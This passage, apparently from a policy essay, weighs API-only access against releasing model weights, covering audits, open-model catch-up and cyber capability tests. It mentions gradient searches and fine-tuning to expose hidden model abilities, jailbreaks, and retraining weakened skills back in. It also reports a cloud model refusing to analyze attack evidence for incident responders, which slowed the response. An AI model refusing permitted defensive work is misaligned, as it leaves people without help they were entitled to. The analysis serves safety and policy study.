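The same restrictions also hinder auditors. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss problems. With the weights, an auditor can use gradients to search for the worst inputs, study the model's internal computations to learn why it fails, and fine-tune it to uncover hidden abilities. Experiments by Xu and colleagues on AI agents support part of this, since zeroth-order search followed by gradients beat either method alone. An auditor limited to queries might therefore pass a model that an attacker with stolen weights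 could easily break.

Closing a feature can also hurt outside research. Egler and colleagues trained every model in their detection study through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI is closing.

This is a strong objection to giving everyone the same narrow API, but a weaker one to keeping the weights private. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work with a model without handing it over, for example through an interface that computes gradients on the developer's servers, or under supervision at the developer's offices. It is harder to settle who decides which auditors qualify, because a developer could favor friendly ones.

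Filters can also block defenders' requests. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* calls this a safety penalty. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company's main cloud model refused to analyze evidence from the attack, which slowed the response. Arranging vetted access beforehand could have prevented that.

A separate objection is that structured access loses its value as open models catch up. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and that Moonshot planned to release the weights on November 4, 2026. Once an open model can do a dangerous task, restricting closed models no longer keeps that ability from anyone who can run the open one.

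General scores may exaggerate how close the models are on dangerous tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested the earlier Kimi K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to NIST, it reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Weakening the ability should protect a released model better than training it to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out a skill the model lacks. Someone with the weights and suitable data could still try to train the skill back in.

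If open models reach a given ability some months after the closed ones, an API can delay the spread of that ability by about that long. The delay can help in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get anything comparable. It helps less against biological weapons, because vaccines and other defenses can take years to develop.
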